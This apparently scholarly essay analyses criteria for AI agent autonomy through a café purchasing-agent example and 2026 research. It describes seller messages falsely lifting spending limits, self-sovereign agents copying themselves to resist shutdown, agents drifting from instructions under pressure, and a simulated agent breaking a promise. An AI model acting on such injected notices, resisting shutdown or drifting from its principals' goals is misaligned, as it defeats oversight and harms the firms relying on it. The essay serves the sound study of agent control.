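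Combining the axes into one score is no easier, because different systems can get the same total. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and human independence add up to 15, but so do 2, 5 and 8. Huang and colleagues think a single index is probably too simple to describe what a system can do, and they left the weights for later work. Sixteen years later, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) still found no proper characterisation of tasks and no easily measurable autonomy metrics, and they proposed their own in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*.

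### What the score leaves out when an agent fails

Even with a perfect unit, the formula would count only what an agent can achieve. Suppose two agents both score 24, and neither can get the cups after a seller sends a false notice about a new bank account. One agent stops when it sees the changed account, while the other sends $20,000 to it. Their scores remain equal because the false notice is on neither agent's list of disturbances it can handle.

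The definition allows goals that a system reaches only with a certain probability, but the same gap remains. An agent that must get 95% of its orders right can meet that goal whether the other 5% are late napkins or payments to a fraudster. The score can even reward bad habits. An agent that guesses about a strange price and is usually right needs fewer interventions than one that stops to ask the manager.

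A defender of this view could add the goal of paying only known accounts. The agent that stopped would then be autonomous with respect to this goal even when it receives a false notice, and the agent that paid would not. This works well for harms the firm has thought of, but not for disturbances nobody listed, where the stress criterion is how predictable the agent's behaviour remains.

Engineers who use the range criterion also consider failure. In Antsaklis's design for an autonomous spacecraft, the controller must detect and identify faults, contain them if possible, and then change how it controls the craft. Recovering this way adds to the conditions the spacecraft can handle, but the score doesn't measure what happens when recovery fails. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do, which helps a firm predict when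 trouble is likely but not what form it will take. Gyagenda and Roth measure reliability separately from the capabilities a task requires.

### Comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks

The best reply to the problem of units is that the measure is for comparing systems, and some comparisons need no unit. Antsaklis says that if two systems achieve the same goals and one does so under a larger set of uncertainties, that one clearly has more autonomy. Suppose the café firm only wants to buy milk, coffee, cups and napkins. Both agents can order all four, but the specialist can handle every disturbance the generalist can, plus a declined card and the feed faults. The specialist is therefore more autonomous on these tasks, whether the feed faults count as one disturbance or three.

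The firm could check this by trying each of the four orders under each of the six disturbances, which makes 24 trials. If the descriptions of the agents are correct, the specialist should pass all 24 and the generalist only the eight with a stock shortage or a price rise.

This reply works, but it covers fewer comparisons than the formula seemed to cover. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison becomes more complex when the goals differ too. Even on the same four orders, neither agent would be clearly ahead if one could handle a frozen feed but not a declined card and the other could do the opposite. The firm would have to decide which problem mattered more, and a firm with a different bank might decide differently.

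Somebody also has to choose the test conditions. Carmakers can restrict a system to divided highways in clear daytime weather. Defining a safe boundary is much harder for an agent that browses the internet, where sites change overnight, and the VentureBeat article calls this one of the biggest unsolved problems. It advises giving agents bounded problems, with limited tools and data. The café firm could do this by writing down an *operating envelope*, the conditions and limits within which the agent is meant to work, such as four products, five known suppliers and $500 per order. The 24 trials would fairly test the agent within that envelope, but they would not include a message from one of those suppliers falsely claiming that the $500 limit no longer applied.

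## Autonomy as self-government: goals and resources of the agent's own

The absence and range criteria concern only how an agent pursues its goals. In philosophy, autonomy depends on whose goals they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*, the word joins the Greek for "self" and "law" and first became prominent in ancient Greece as a description of self-governing city-states. In the philosophical sense, the café's agent could work alone for a month, cope with every supplier failure and still not be autonomous, because the firm gave it its goal.

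### Kant, Frankfurt and Dworkin on self-rule

Immanuel Kant held that a free person obeys laws that come from the person's own will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares this with a free state, whose citizens make the laws they obey, as opposed to a colony, whose laws come from abroad. Kant called obeying a law from outside *heteronomy*. The café's agent is a clear example, since it keeps each order below $500 because the firm imposed that limit.

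For Kant, the law has to be one that a rational being could lay down for everyone, so acting on whatever one happens to want doesn't count as autonomy either. If the café's agent began to hoard napkins, and this served no goal that anyone else had given it, Kant still would not call the hoarding autonomous.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin asked for less. In Frankfurt's account, people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of that craving. If the addict acts on the craving anyway, the addict's will is not free. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Dworkin at first required people to identify with their motives. He later required instead that they be able to ask whether they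 do, among other conditions.

On strict versions of this view, the origin of a person's approval of her motives doesn't matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, an addict who doesn't object to her addiction governs herself. A machine whose goals somebody else installed could therefore govern itself too, provided it has a point of view from which to approve or reject them. A language model can write that it approves of the café's budget, but it can just as easily write the same about any other budget. The statement would be better evidence of a point of view if it affected what the agent bought.

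### Control over one's own behaviour

The philosopher Michael Wheeler adapts the idea of self-rule to machines in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. For a machine, governing means controlling, as the governor of a steam engine controls its speed. An autonomous machine is therefore one that controls its own behaviour. It need not control everything that affects it. A skilled footballer cannot control the wind but can allow for it and still score from a free kick.

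Wheeler takes three conditions for this kind of control from Margaret Boden, who wrote about AI and artificial life. A machine can meet each condition more or less fully, so autonomy is also a matter of degree.

The machine's own experience should shape the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. If two cafés installed identical agents and each agent learned from its own deliveries, after a year one agent might avoid a supplier that the other still used.

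The mechanisms should also be self-generated rather than follow a designer's master plan. A well-known computer simulation gives each bird three rules: don't get too close to your neighbours, don't get too far away, and match their speed. Flocks form and steer around obstacles, although none of the rules is about flocks. Some chemical reactions organise themselves too, so this condition is not enough by itself.

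Finally, the machine should be able to reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. Such an agent might notice that the cheapest cups leak and revise how it compares suppliers.

The café's agent could make some progress on all three conditions without choosing its own purpose. Wheeler therefore adds his own condition, that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and adapt it to experience and evidence. What makes a plan the agent's own is a hard question about the self, and perhaps about consciousness. Wheeler suggests an easier question, whether a machine could take up new beliefs, desires and values in response to evidence. He cites work suggesting that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities that AI has long used. This is more convincing for beliefs than for values. The café's agent can learn from sales figures that customers prefer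 oat milk, but it is harder to say what evidence would show that it should care about the cafés.

Wheeler also accepts a milder sense of autonomy, in which people give a system significant control over some area, as they do with self-driving cars. The café's agent is already autonomous in this sense, but this milder sense is close to the absence criterion and depends little on whose goals the agent has.

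### Choosing goals and choosing means

Computer scientists often define self-government in weaker terms. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". They count a thermostat as a very simple case, though its agenda is whatever temperature somebody has set, so an agenda in their sense requires less than Wheeler's life-plan. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed an even weaker definition, under which a system is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct outside stimulus. A script that orders cups whenever its internal clock reaches Monday morning would qualify.

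The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a more useful distinction between autonomy in means and autonomy in goals. An agent has autonomy in means if it decides how to reach a goal. It has autonomy in goals if it also has goals of its own and adopts other people's goals only when doing so serves its own. The café's agent chooses suppliers, quantities and delivery times, but the firm set its goal of keeping the cafés stocked.

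Whether an artificial agent could choose its final goal is disputed. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) reports that most writers on the long-term risks of AI think it could not do so rationally. An agent whose final goal is well-stocked cafés would foresee that dropping the goal would lead to empty shelves, and its current goal gives it a reason to avoid that. Totschnig replies that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. An agent that came to understand what cafés are for might conclude that full shelves matter only because customers want coffee. But it would be hard to tell whether its goal had changed or it had worked out what the firm wanted all along.

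### An agent that pays its own bills

Another version of the criterion looks at who pays for the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI systems that could sustain their own operation, and define them by four properties:

- *Operational independence*: the agent performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- *Resource autonomy*: it earns, manages and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
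- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as its environment changes.

An agent would acquire these properties in stages. At level 1, a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power and can stop it by withdrawing them. At level 2, it covers its own costs, but people can still stop it by shutting down the computer it runs on. At level 3, it can start copies of itself on other computers, and some copies will survive if new ones appear faster than people shut down old ones. At level 4, it can also update its own strategies, tools and code.

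The condition for level 2 is that expected revenue at least covers operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Suppose the café's agent left the firm and sold purchasing advice for $60 a day. If it spent $25 a day on inference, $8 on tools, $10 on computers, $2 on fees, and $10 on failed attempts, it would have $5 left over. If a broken price feed doubled the cost of failed attempts to $20, the agent would lose $5 a day.

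Agents' actual profit margins also look thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that model would have about $32 a week for everything else. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, even Manus, one of the most advanced agents at the time, completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. That result predates this year's models, but no fully self-sovereign agent existed when Qu and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2026.

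Such an agent would have its own money, but not necessarily its own goals. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue a high-level objective set by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and never rewrite it. Similarly, a charitable foundation can outlive its founder and support itself through investments while still spending the money as the founder's charter requires. The agent's money might not be entirely its own either. If all copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds.

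An agent that chooses only how to pursue its developer's goal can still cause harm. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue might discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended either.

### Loans and elections among AI agents

Agents forming an economy without being told to might suggest that they have goals of their own. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether economic relations emerge when agents receive no social or economic strategy. They ran 24 simulated worlds for 25 days, each with six identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. An agent dropped out when it reached zero, so one that neither earned nor received energy would run out by day 13.

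Each day, three cybersecurity puzzles offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give each other energy, but they had no instructions to lend, share or bargain. In half of the 12 worlds in the main comparison, the elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had only a title, and the software assigned the puzzles at random.

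The agents in those 12 worlds transferred energy 86 times, although two worlds had no transfers. Of the 34 transfers to agents with too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. Some agents made loans, and some traded votes for access to puzzles. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for support, won the election, gave the work to others and then admitted to breaking its promise. Work and energy were distributed less equally where leaders could assign puzzles, by 0.085 on an index that averages two Gini coefficients. A Gini coefficient is 0 under perfect equality and approaches 1 as one agent gets everything.

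In a separate world without puzzles, the agents talked and chose how to provide public resources, but transferred nothing to each other. That was only one world, but it suggests the agents needed something worth trading.

These results are good evidence of autonomy in means, since nobody told the agents to offer loans or trade votes, but much weaker evidence of autonomy in goals. The standard prompt included an instruction to survive, which could by itself explain why the agents valued energy. Zhang and Shang removed that instruction in four worlds, and the number of transfers that kept another agent going changed by only half a transfer per world. Running out of energy still ended an agent's participation, though, so the agents still had a reason to want more.

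In four other worlds, energy became a number with no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but the agents kept competing for puzzles, with 36 promises of access and 89 contested elections. They were competing for work they no longer needed, which might look like a goal of their own. But developers train these models to complete tasks, using text full of human elections and deals, and that could explain it as well. The two model families also reacted very differently to the change:

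| Change per world when energy lost its consequences | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | −19.5 | −0.5 |
| Transfers that kept another agent going | −6 | 0 |
| Promises of access to puzzles | 0 | +13.5 |
| Votes traded for puzzles | 0 | +1.5 |

Both families had the same rules, so much of the difference probably comes from how their makers built and trained them. With only two worlds per family, chance could explain some of it. Still, if the makers' choices shape what the agents do, the behaviour is weaker evidence that the agents set their own goals.

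### A society of agents or of their operators

The same question arises for groups of agents. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents form a society of their own only if they reason and act independently. A user may give an agent a high-level goal, but the agent has to make most of the decisions. Trading algorithms don't qualify because they rigidly execute strategies that people programmed, even though they interact in large numbers, under the rules of an exchange, each for its own firm's profit. Lee and colleagues therefore call them a society of the operating firms and trace any collective patterns to human design choices.

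They are right that the goals and strategies belong to the firms, but it doesn't follow that the firms chose the patterns. The simulated birds form flocks even though none of their three rules is about flocking, and fixed trading rules could similarly produce a result that no firm wanted. The argument also doesn't cover algorithms that learn, such as those in the model Hadfield and Koh describe, which learned to collude without being programmed to.

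Language-model agents are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues find it difficult to tell from public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, how much an agent decided for itself and how much its user prompted it. The café's manager could check the agent's instructions, but a supplier who saw only its orders could not.

### Goals that come from the makers

The main objection to calling any current AI system self-governing is that its goals come from its makers. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) develop this objection using the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. They argue that having been engineered would undermine a robot's autonomy even if it had all the capacities usually required of a moral agent.

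Human goals have outside causes too. Parents and schools give a child her language, many of her tastes and much of her conscience. If outside causes were enough to rule out autonomy, hardly anyone would have it. Some philosophers hold that nobody governs an action that outside events fully determine, but that view applies equally to people, so it gives no special reason to deny autonomy to machines.

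This reply defeats the simple version of the objection, but some outside causes threaten autonomy more than others. If indoctrination left someone unable to question her own attitudes, her "programmers", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, would seem to govern her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men, and who on reflection approves of her own submissive role. Her approval doesn't seem to be enough for autonomy, because she cannot question the values behind it. But if she must examine those values in light of further values, it is unclear where the examination should end.

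Whether an agent can question and revise its goal, and whether somebody else can still rewrite it, seem to matter more than where the goal came from. Parents cannot change a grown daughter's values overnight, but the café firm can change its agent's goal by editing a sentence, and the developer can retrain the model. If a self-sovereign agent's developer disappeared, perhaps nobody could rewrite its goal any more, but the agent could not revise it either, so it still would not seem to govern itself.

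Most firms that buy a purchasing agent would not want it to choose its own goals, because they are paying for it to pursue theirs. One possible advantage, according to Wheeler, is that an agent able to reflect on how its actions affect others and adapt its plans might avoid harm that a less reflective one would cause unknowingly, provided that it cared about people. On the Thursday when cups tripled in price, such an agent might realise that splitting the order would defeat the purpose of the $500 limit, and refuse to do it. It might also decide that the cafés should give up paper cups, and the manager could not know on Wednesday which to expect.

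## Autonomy as predictable behaviour under stress

If the café's manager could know on Wednesday what the purchasing agent would do on Thursday, leaving it alone for a day would be much less risky. Under the stress criterion, an agent is therefore autonomous to the extent that its behaviour stays predictable when conditions turn bad and nobody steps in. Good behaviour on a quiet day is poor evidence of autonomy, because even a crude ordering script behaves well when prices are stable and every message is honest.

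The other three criteria have well-known defenders, but this one seems to have no standard scholarly statement, so this section reconstructs it from engineering and governance writing, some of it by companies that sell agents. The closest short statement is in *Predictable Autonomy*, by the vendor OpenAgents. According to that piece, people often call an agent autonomous because its model can do many steps, but autonomy matters when a process can act "over time without causing chaos". The company describes its product as an agreed outcome over a stated period, such as the next 24 to 48 hours, with limits on budget and tools, objective checks on the work, and known ways of failing. When the agent fails in one of those ways, it pauses and asks a human.

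An agent that fails to buy cups on Thursday falls short of Antsaklis's range criterion, but it can still meet the stress criterion if the firm could foresee how it would fail.

### Four things "predictable" can mean

Suppose the firm replays that Thursday ten times in a simulation. "Predictable" could mean that the agent does the same thing every time, or that it stays inside stated limits whichever supplier it picks. It could also mean that the firm knows when the agent is likely to fail, for instance whenever the price feed freezes, or that counterparties such as the cup supplier can foresee what the agent will do.

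An agent can have one of these properties without the others. If it splits the cup order into two of $270 in all ten replays, its behaviour is repeatable, but the firm will still object. If it picks at random among three approved suppliers, it may never repeat itself exactly yet always stay within its limits. An agent that overspends whenever the feed freezes breaks its limits, but a firm that knows this can switch it off in time. A fraudster may foresee that the agent will believe any message about bank details, even if the firm doesn't know this.

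The criterion is best based on whether an agent stays inside stated limits. Requiring identical results would be too strict, because agents built on language models often vary from run to run, and most of that variation is harmless. How much they vary has to be measured. Stated limits also help with the other kinds of foresight. For example, they let a supplier predict at least that the agent will never pay into an unapproved account.

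Stress comes in several kinds too, and an agent may handle one and not another.

| Kind of stress | Example for the cafés | What the firm might want |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The price feed keeps returning Wednesday's prices | Check each price at checkout |
| Overload | Hundreds of sellers send offers in one hour | Deal with approved suppliers first |
| Scarcity | Only one supplier has any cups left | Buy a smaller quantity |
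| Market shock | Cups triple in price | Hold the order and ask |
| Hostile counterparty | A seller falsely says that the order limit no longer applies | Accept new limits only from the manager |

### A precise version

The criterion becomes testable with a formula. The one below is an original proposal, and no published source is responsible for it:

P(agent stays inside E throughout T | stress s, no human intervention) ≥ 1 − δ, for every s in S

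S is a named set of stresses. E is the agent's operating envelope, which the firm sets in advance and discloses to the people who rely on the agent. T is a period, such as one day, and δ is the highest chance those people will accept of the agent leaving the envelope. The envelope's conditions include the stresses in S, so staying inside E means keeping to its limits while the stress lasts.

The condition must hold "for every s" because an average can hide a weakness that someone could exploit. Suppose an agent always keeps to its limits under faults, overload, scarcity and market shocks, but breaks them on 5% of days with a hostile seller. Its average failure rate over the five kinds of stress is only 1%, but a fraudster would choose the hostile message every time and succeed on one day in 20.

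The firm could estimate these probabilities by running simulated bad days. An agent that left its envelope 1% of the time would get through 299 independent trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 299 clean trials are fairly good evidence that δ is below 0.01 for one kind of stress. But on Thursday a fault, a market shock and a hostile seller occurred together, and an agent that copes with each alone may not cope with all three. Five kinds of stress can occur, alone or together, in 31 ways, and running 299 clean trials for each would take about 9,300 trials.

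This method can't establish much smaller values of δ. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible to achieve with AI components at present. Demonstrating that rate by trials would take some 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Buying cups doesn't require such a low failure rate, but a firm might want similar confidence that the agent will never empty its bank account. For that, it needs a control that blocks the payment whatever the agent decides.

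Hostile counterparties cause a further problem because, unlike random faults, they search for weaknesses. An agent that has resisted 299 false notices may believe the 300th if its writer has studied the first 299. The estimate for this kind of stress therefore depends on how skilled the attackers in the test were.

### The bad Thursday with an envelope

Suppose the café firm turns its loose instructions into an envelope:

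- The agent spends at most $500 a day on any one product, however many orders it places.
- It spends at most $1,500 a day in total.
- It never pays more than 1.5 times the last price it paid for the same item.
- It pays only into accounts that the manager has approved, and only the manager can change a limit.
- If an order would break a limit, the agent holds it, messages the manager and waits.
- Meanwhile it keeps buying whatever it can buy within the limits.

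On Thursday, the cups cost $540, which is three times the last price of $180 and over the $500 limit. Splitting the order wouldn't help, because both halves count towards the same daily limit. The agent therefore holds the order and messages the manager. It ignores the false notice about limits and bank accounts because the notice came from a seller. The frozen feed does little harm because the agent compares the checkout price with the price it last paid. The agent also keeps buying milk. The cafés may run out of cups by Saturday, but the agent has stayed inside its envelope all day.

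Under the absence criterion, stopping to ask lowers the agent's autonomy. Under the stress criterion, the message is part of the agent's behaviour, and only the manager's reply would be an intervention. The agent's autonomy then depends on how it behaves if no reply comes. It stays inside the envelope if it keeps holding the order while the manager is on a plane, but not if it waits half an hour and then pays $540. A tester can check this by leaving every message unanswered.

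The last rule in the list prevents an agent from passing the test by doing nothing. Sifakis distinguishes *invariant goals*, which an agent must respect at all times, such as keeping a positive bank balance, from *transient goals*, which it completes and then sets aside, such as buying this week's milk. He points out that invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress. If an envelope had only invariant goals, the easiest way for the firm to satisfy it would be to switch the agent off. Even with some transient goals added, a very simple machine such as a thermostat might qualify.

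The envelope also limits what a mistake can cost. Under the original rules, the agent could spend $20,000 in one morning. Now it can spend at most $4,500 during a three-day absence, provided it keeps to the daily total.

### Cases that nobody wrote down

The best argument for caring about behaviour under stress comes from economics, and builds on Hadfield and Koh's comparison of an AI agent's goal to an incomplete contract. Human organisations have ways of handling the gaps in their contracts. In an earlier draft, Hadfield and Koh describe *relational contracts*, informal agreements that no court enforces but that people keep because they value the future relationship. Shared norms guide the parties when something happens that they never discussed. A human buyer told to get cups at the "lowest reasonable cost" would probably ring the manager before paying triple, and a regular supplier would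 expect that call.

People have fewer grounds for predicting how an AI agent will behave. Hadfield and Koh note that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising, and that researchers still understand little about how agents behave in complex conditions unlike their training. An agent also has no obvious stake in next year's business with the cup supplier. Hadfield and Koh leave open how to build agents that are as competent with norms as people are.

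The café's instructions were written for ordinary days and cover them well enough, so their gaps matter most on bad days. On Thursday, the firm depends on what the agent does in a situation the instructions don't mention. So does the supplier, who has to decide whether to set aside cups for an order that may never be completed. People can safely leave an agent unattended only if they can foresee what it will do in situations like this, however rarely it has needed help before.

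Hadfield and Koh don't draw this conclusion about the word "autonomous". Their argument does more to show when a firm should let an agent work unsupervised than what the word means, and a critic could say that going from one to the other redefines the word.

This argument is also in tension with the precise version, because it concerns cases that nobody foresaw, while the formula covers only a named set of stresses. Limits can partly resolve this, because a limit can be stated without listing the conditions under which it applies. A daily limit of $1,500 is just as clear during a flood, a strike or a kind of fraud that nobody has invented yet. But the firm's trials are evidence only about the stresses it tested. For other stresses, the firm would want something other than the agent's judgement to enforce the limit, such as a payment card that declines further charges.

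### Authorised acts and degraded mode

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), Laurent Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, works out this kind of enforcement for the computer systems of large organisations. He defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to have an authorised act executed, within limits of scope and time, without needing a human to take part at that moment. As in the first criterion, the agent acts without human intervention, but Goujon adds that the organisation must have authorised the act.

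In Goujon's model, a language model can only propose an act. A separate policy engine applies fixed rules to allow or refuse it. If the act is allowed, another component issues a short-lived token for that act alone, and a checkpoint compares the token with the act before letting it through. The language model may propose something different on every run, but the checkpoint blocks any act without a valid token. Goujon claims this guarantee only if the checkpoint works correctly and covers every route, the cryptographic keys are safe, and the system executes exactly the act that the checkpoint verified. His book is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its performance figures are targets rather than measurements.

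One of Goujon's rules would help with the false notice. The policy engine may grant permission only on facts that a component other than the agent has confirmed, and the agent's reports about itself can only tighten the limits. If the café's agent believed the seller and reported that its limit was now $5,000, the report would not raise the limit. Splitting the order is harder to prevent. If the written rule is $500 per order, each $270 order complies and gets its token. Goujon accepts that the guarantee covers only what the policies can express, so the rules still have the incompleteness that Hadfield and Koh describe.

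With controls like these, the predictability lies partly in the agent's surroundings. The precise version can reasonably count automatic controls as part of the agent, because no human steps in when a card refuses a charge. But then an agent may lose its autonomy when the firm moves it to another card. A seller who calls an agent autonomous in this sense would have to say which controls come with it.

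Goujon also describes a *degraded mode*, in which an agent keeps working with reduced powers after something it depends on fails. In his example, a retailer's central stock database is unavailable for 47 minutes. The stock agent keeps answering from a local copy and negotiates with the agents of regional warehouses. It follows a caution policy, refusing orders that would lose money and putting unclear cases on hold. When the database returns, the system reconciles the transactions automatically and passes about ten of them to people.

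If the policy engine itself fails, the rules are stricter. The agent may continue with minor acts under a narrow, short-lived permission it already holds. Acts that Goujon classes as highly critical, including those with financial effect, must wait until the engine is working again, because he prefers a refusal to a permission that nobody can reliably revoke. Under his rules, the café's agent could keep buying milk if its price feed failed, but couldn't buy anything if its policy engine failed. Both outcomes would be inconvenient, but the manager could know about both on Wednesday.

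A blog post by pravitech, *The Autonomy Gradient*, presents the same idea less formally. It describes two bad habits of agents in trouble, halting and guessing, and recommends that they instead keep working with less authority. An agent might go on drafting orders, for example, while a person places them. The trigger should be hard evidence such as tool errors or missing data, because pravitech considers a model's own confidence score too brittle. The agent should lose authority at once but regain it slowly, so that an unstable connection doesn't make it switch back and forth.

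Another blog, tianpan.co (2026), suggests returning an agent to its previous level of autonomy and alerting an engineer when it crosses a numerical threshold, such as an error rate above 5% over an hour or the rate of human overrides doubling within four hours. These thresholds suit an agent with thousands of transactions. The café's agent places six orders a day, so a single mistake could put its hourly error rate at 100%. The firm would do better with triggers based on single events, such as a price that has tripled.

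An agent that drops a level in this way does what the stress criterion requires, but becomes less autonomous by the absence criterion. The downgrade also gives an attacker a new target. As pravitech warns, someone could force it with malformed requests and plant a message for the human reviewer. If the café's agent forwarded the seller's false notice along with its question, the manager might believe the notice.

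### Drift under pressure

An envelope is of little use if the agent stops keeping to it over time. Goujon lists as one threat to his model that an agent under sustained pressure may gradually depart from its explicit instructions without any change to its parameters. He recommends periodic recalibration and comparing the agent's logs over time.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested for such drift in a simulated stock market. Each agent managed a portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to choose low-emission companies instead. The researchers measured drift at each step by where the money was:

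drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

When the budget is fully invested, drift is the share in the wrong stocks, so $80,000 in the right ones and $20,000 in the wrong ones gives a drift of 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models, from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several of the newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio and message history from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the stock-trading tests. Most models also varied a lot between runs, which Menon and colleagues take as a sign that their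 resistance depends on small details of the context.

This could easily happen at the cafés. Suppose an old agent regularly split orders, and the firm replaced it with a better model but kept the old order history. The new model might pass every test that starts without that history, then continue splitting orders at the cafés because the history is full of split orders. The set S should therefore include inherited histories as well as outside events.

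A simple test of obedience wouldn't reveal this drift. Menon and colleagues also gave the agents a system instruction to maximise profit, followed directly by a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system instruction in every run. Qwen3-235B, which had drifted badly elsewhere, followed it next most often, while some models that had resisted drift better usually obeyed the user. These are simulations with ten runs per setting, and a smaller experiment with hospital triage suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment. The results are still good evidence that testing an agent in calm conditions can't replace testing it under pressure.

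Drift can also follow a pattern. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure in the opposite direction. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to almost complete violation once comments in the code contained arguments against its instructions. Violations tended to increase over time, so an early check would have missed many of them. A firm that knew the direction of the drift could foresee some of these failures, but an attacker who knew it might invent a security concern to talk the agent out of a legitimate instruction.

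### An agent that is predictably bad

Predictability under stress is not enough to make an agent autonomous. An agent that pays every invoice with changed bank details is highly predictable, but undesirable.

The precise version avoids this result because an agent has to stay inside an envelope, and paying unapproved accounts falls outside the café's envelope. But a careless firm could write an envelope that lets the agent spend $20,000 on anything, and almost any agent would pass. Pravitech's post describes a financial company whose agent could refund up to $500 per request. One Friday afternoon, a customer made several $480 requests, which totalled more than $1,900 in under two hours. The agent never exceeded its per-request limit, and nobody noticed until Monday. The post doesn't name the company, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. Calling an agent autonomous in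 this sense therefore tells us very little unless we also know its envelope.

An agent can stay within a good envelope and still make bad decisions. Okoone's *The agent-autonomy question is really an authority question* points out that compliance with a spending limit shows that the limit worked, but showing that the agent buys well takes separate evidence. The café's agent could buy stale coffee for $310 every week without breaking a rule. A defender of the predictability criterion should concede this, but the absence criterion doesn't measure judgement either. If an agent is predictably mediocre, the firm can at least decide in advance whether it is worth having.

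Some failures also matter much more than others. Reid (2016), in *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments*, distinguishes normal failures, which an operation can tolerate and recover from, from decisive ones, which end it. The café firm could accept running out of cups on one bad day in ten but require a far smaller δ for losing a month's budget.

Good envelopes for single agents don't guarantee a good outcome for a market. In the Flash Crash of 2010, about $1 trillion of value disappeared within 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Hadfield and Koh cite research showing that automated market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, could bear less risk than traditional ones and so could not absorb the selling. A program that stops buying at its risk limit is doing what its owner expects, but when many programs stop together, sellers may find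 no buyers, and no owner could predict that from their own program's envelope.

### Predictable limits and predictable moves

Traders and bidders sometimes gain by being unpredictable. If the café's agent always bought cups at 9:00 on Monday morning, a supplier could raise the price at 8:55. If a fund sold a large holding in equal slices every ten minutes, others could sell just ahead of it. A fully predictable agent in such contests will lose money to anyone paying attention, so the stress criterion might seem to favour bad traders.

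This objection applies to predictable moves but not to predictable limits. The café's agent can choose the day, the hour and the supplier at random and still never spend more than $500 a day on cups. The firm needs to know that Thursday's order will stay within that limit and that the money won't go to a stranger, but it doesn't need to know which supplier will get the order.

The same distinction between an agent's moves and its limits helps with a conflict in ordinary engineering usage, where two descriptions of autonomy seem to count predictability against it. An agent can respond in a novel way within limits that everybody knows, for instance by proposing thicker paper bags for cold drinks when cups run out. *Autonomy*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, describes automation as predictable and open to exhaustive testing, while autonomy brings a capacity for novel responses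 that calls for new methods of verification. Reid goes further and calls a machine autonomous only to the extent that it shows plasticity.

Limits also block some good purchases. Suppose the agent finds a new supplier on Thursday with good cups at $190. The manager hasn't approved that supplier's account, so the agent has to hold the order, and the cafés miss a bargain that a less restricted agent would have taken. The firm can loosen the rule, but then it is harder to predict where the money will go.

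Counterparties can exploit knowledge of an agent's limits as well as its moves. If the cup supplier learned that the agent will pay up to 1.5 times the last price, it could ask $270 for the usual $180 order. The firm should therefore tell the manager and its insurer all of the agent's limits, but not tell suppliers the price ceiling. Suppliers do need to know that a confirmed order stands and that the agent never pays into a new account on request. Disclosing the account rule may also discourage fraudsters.

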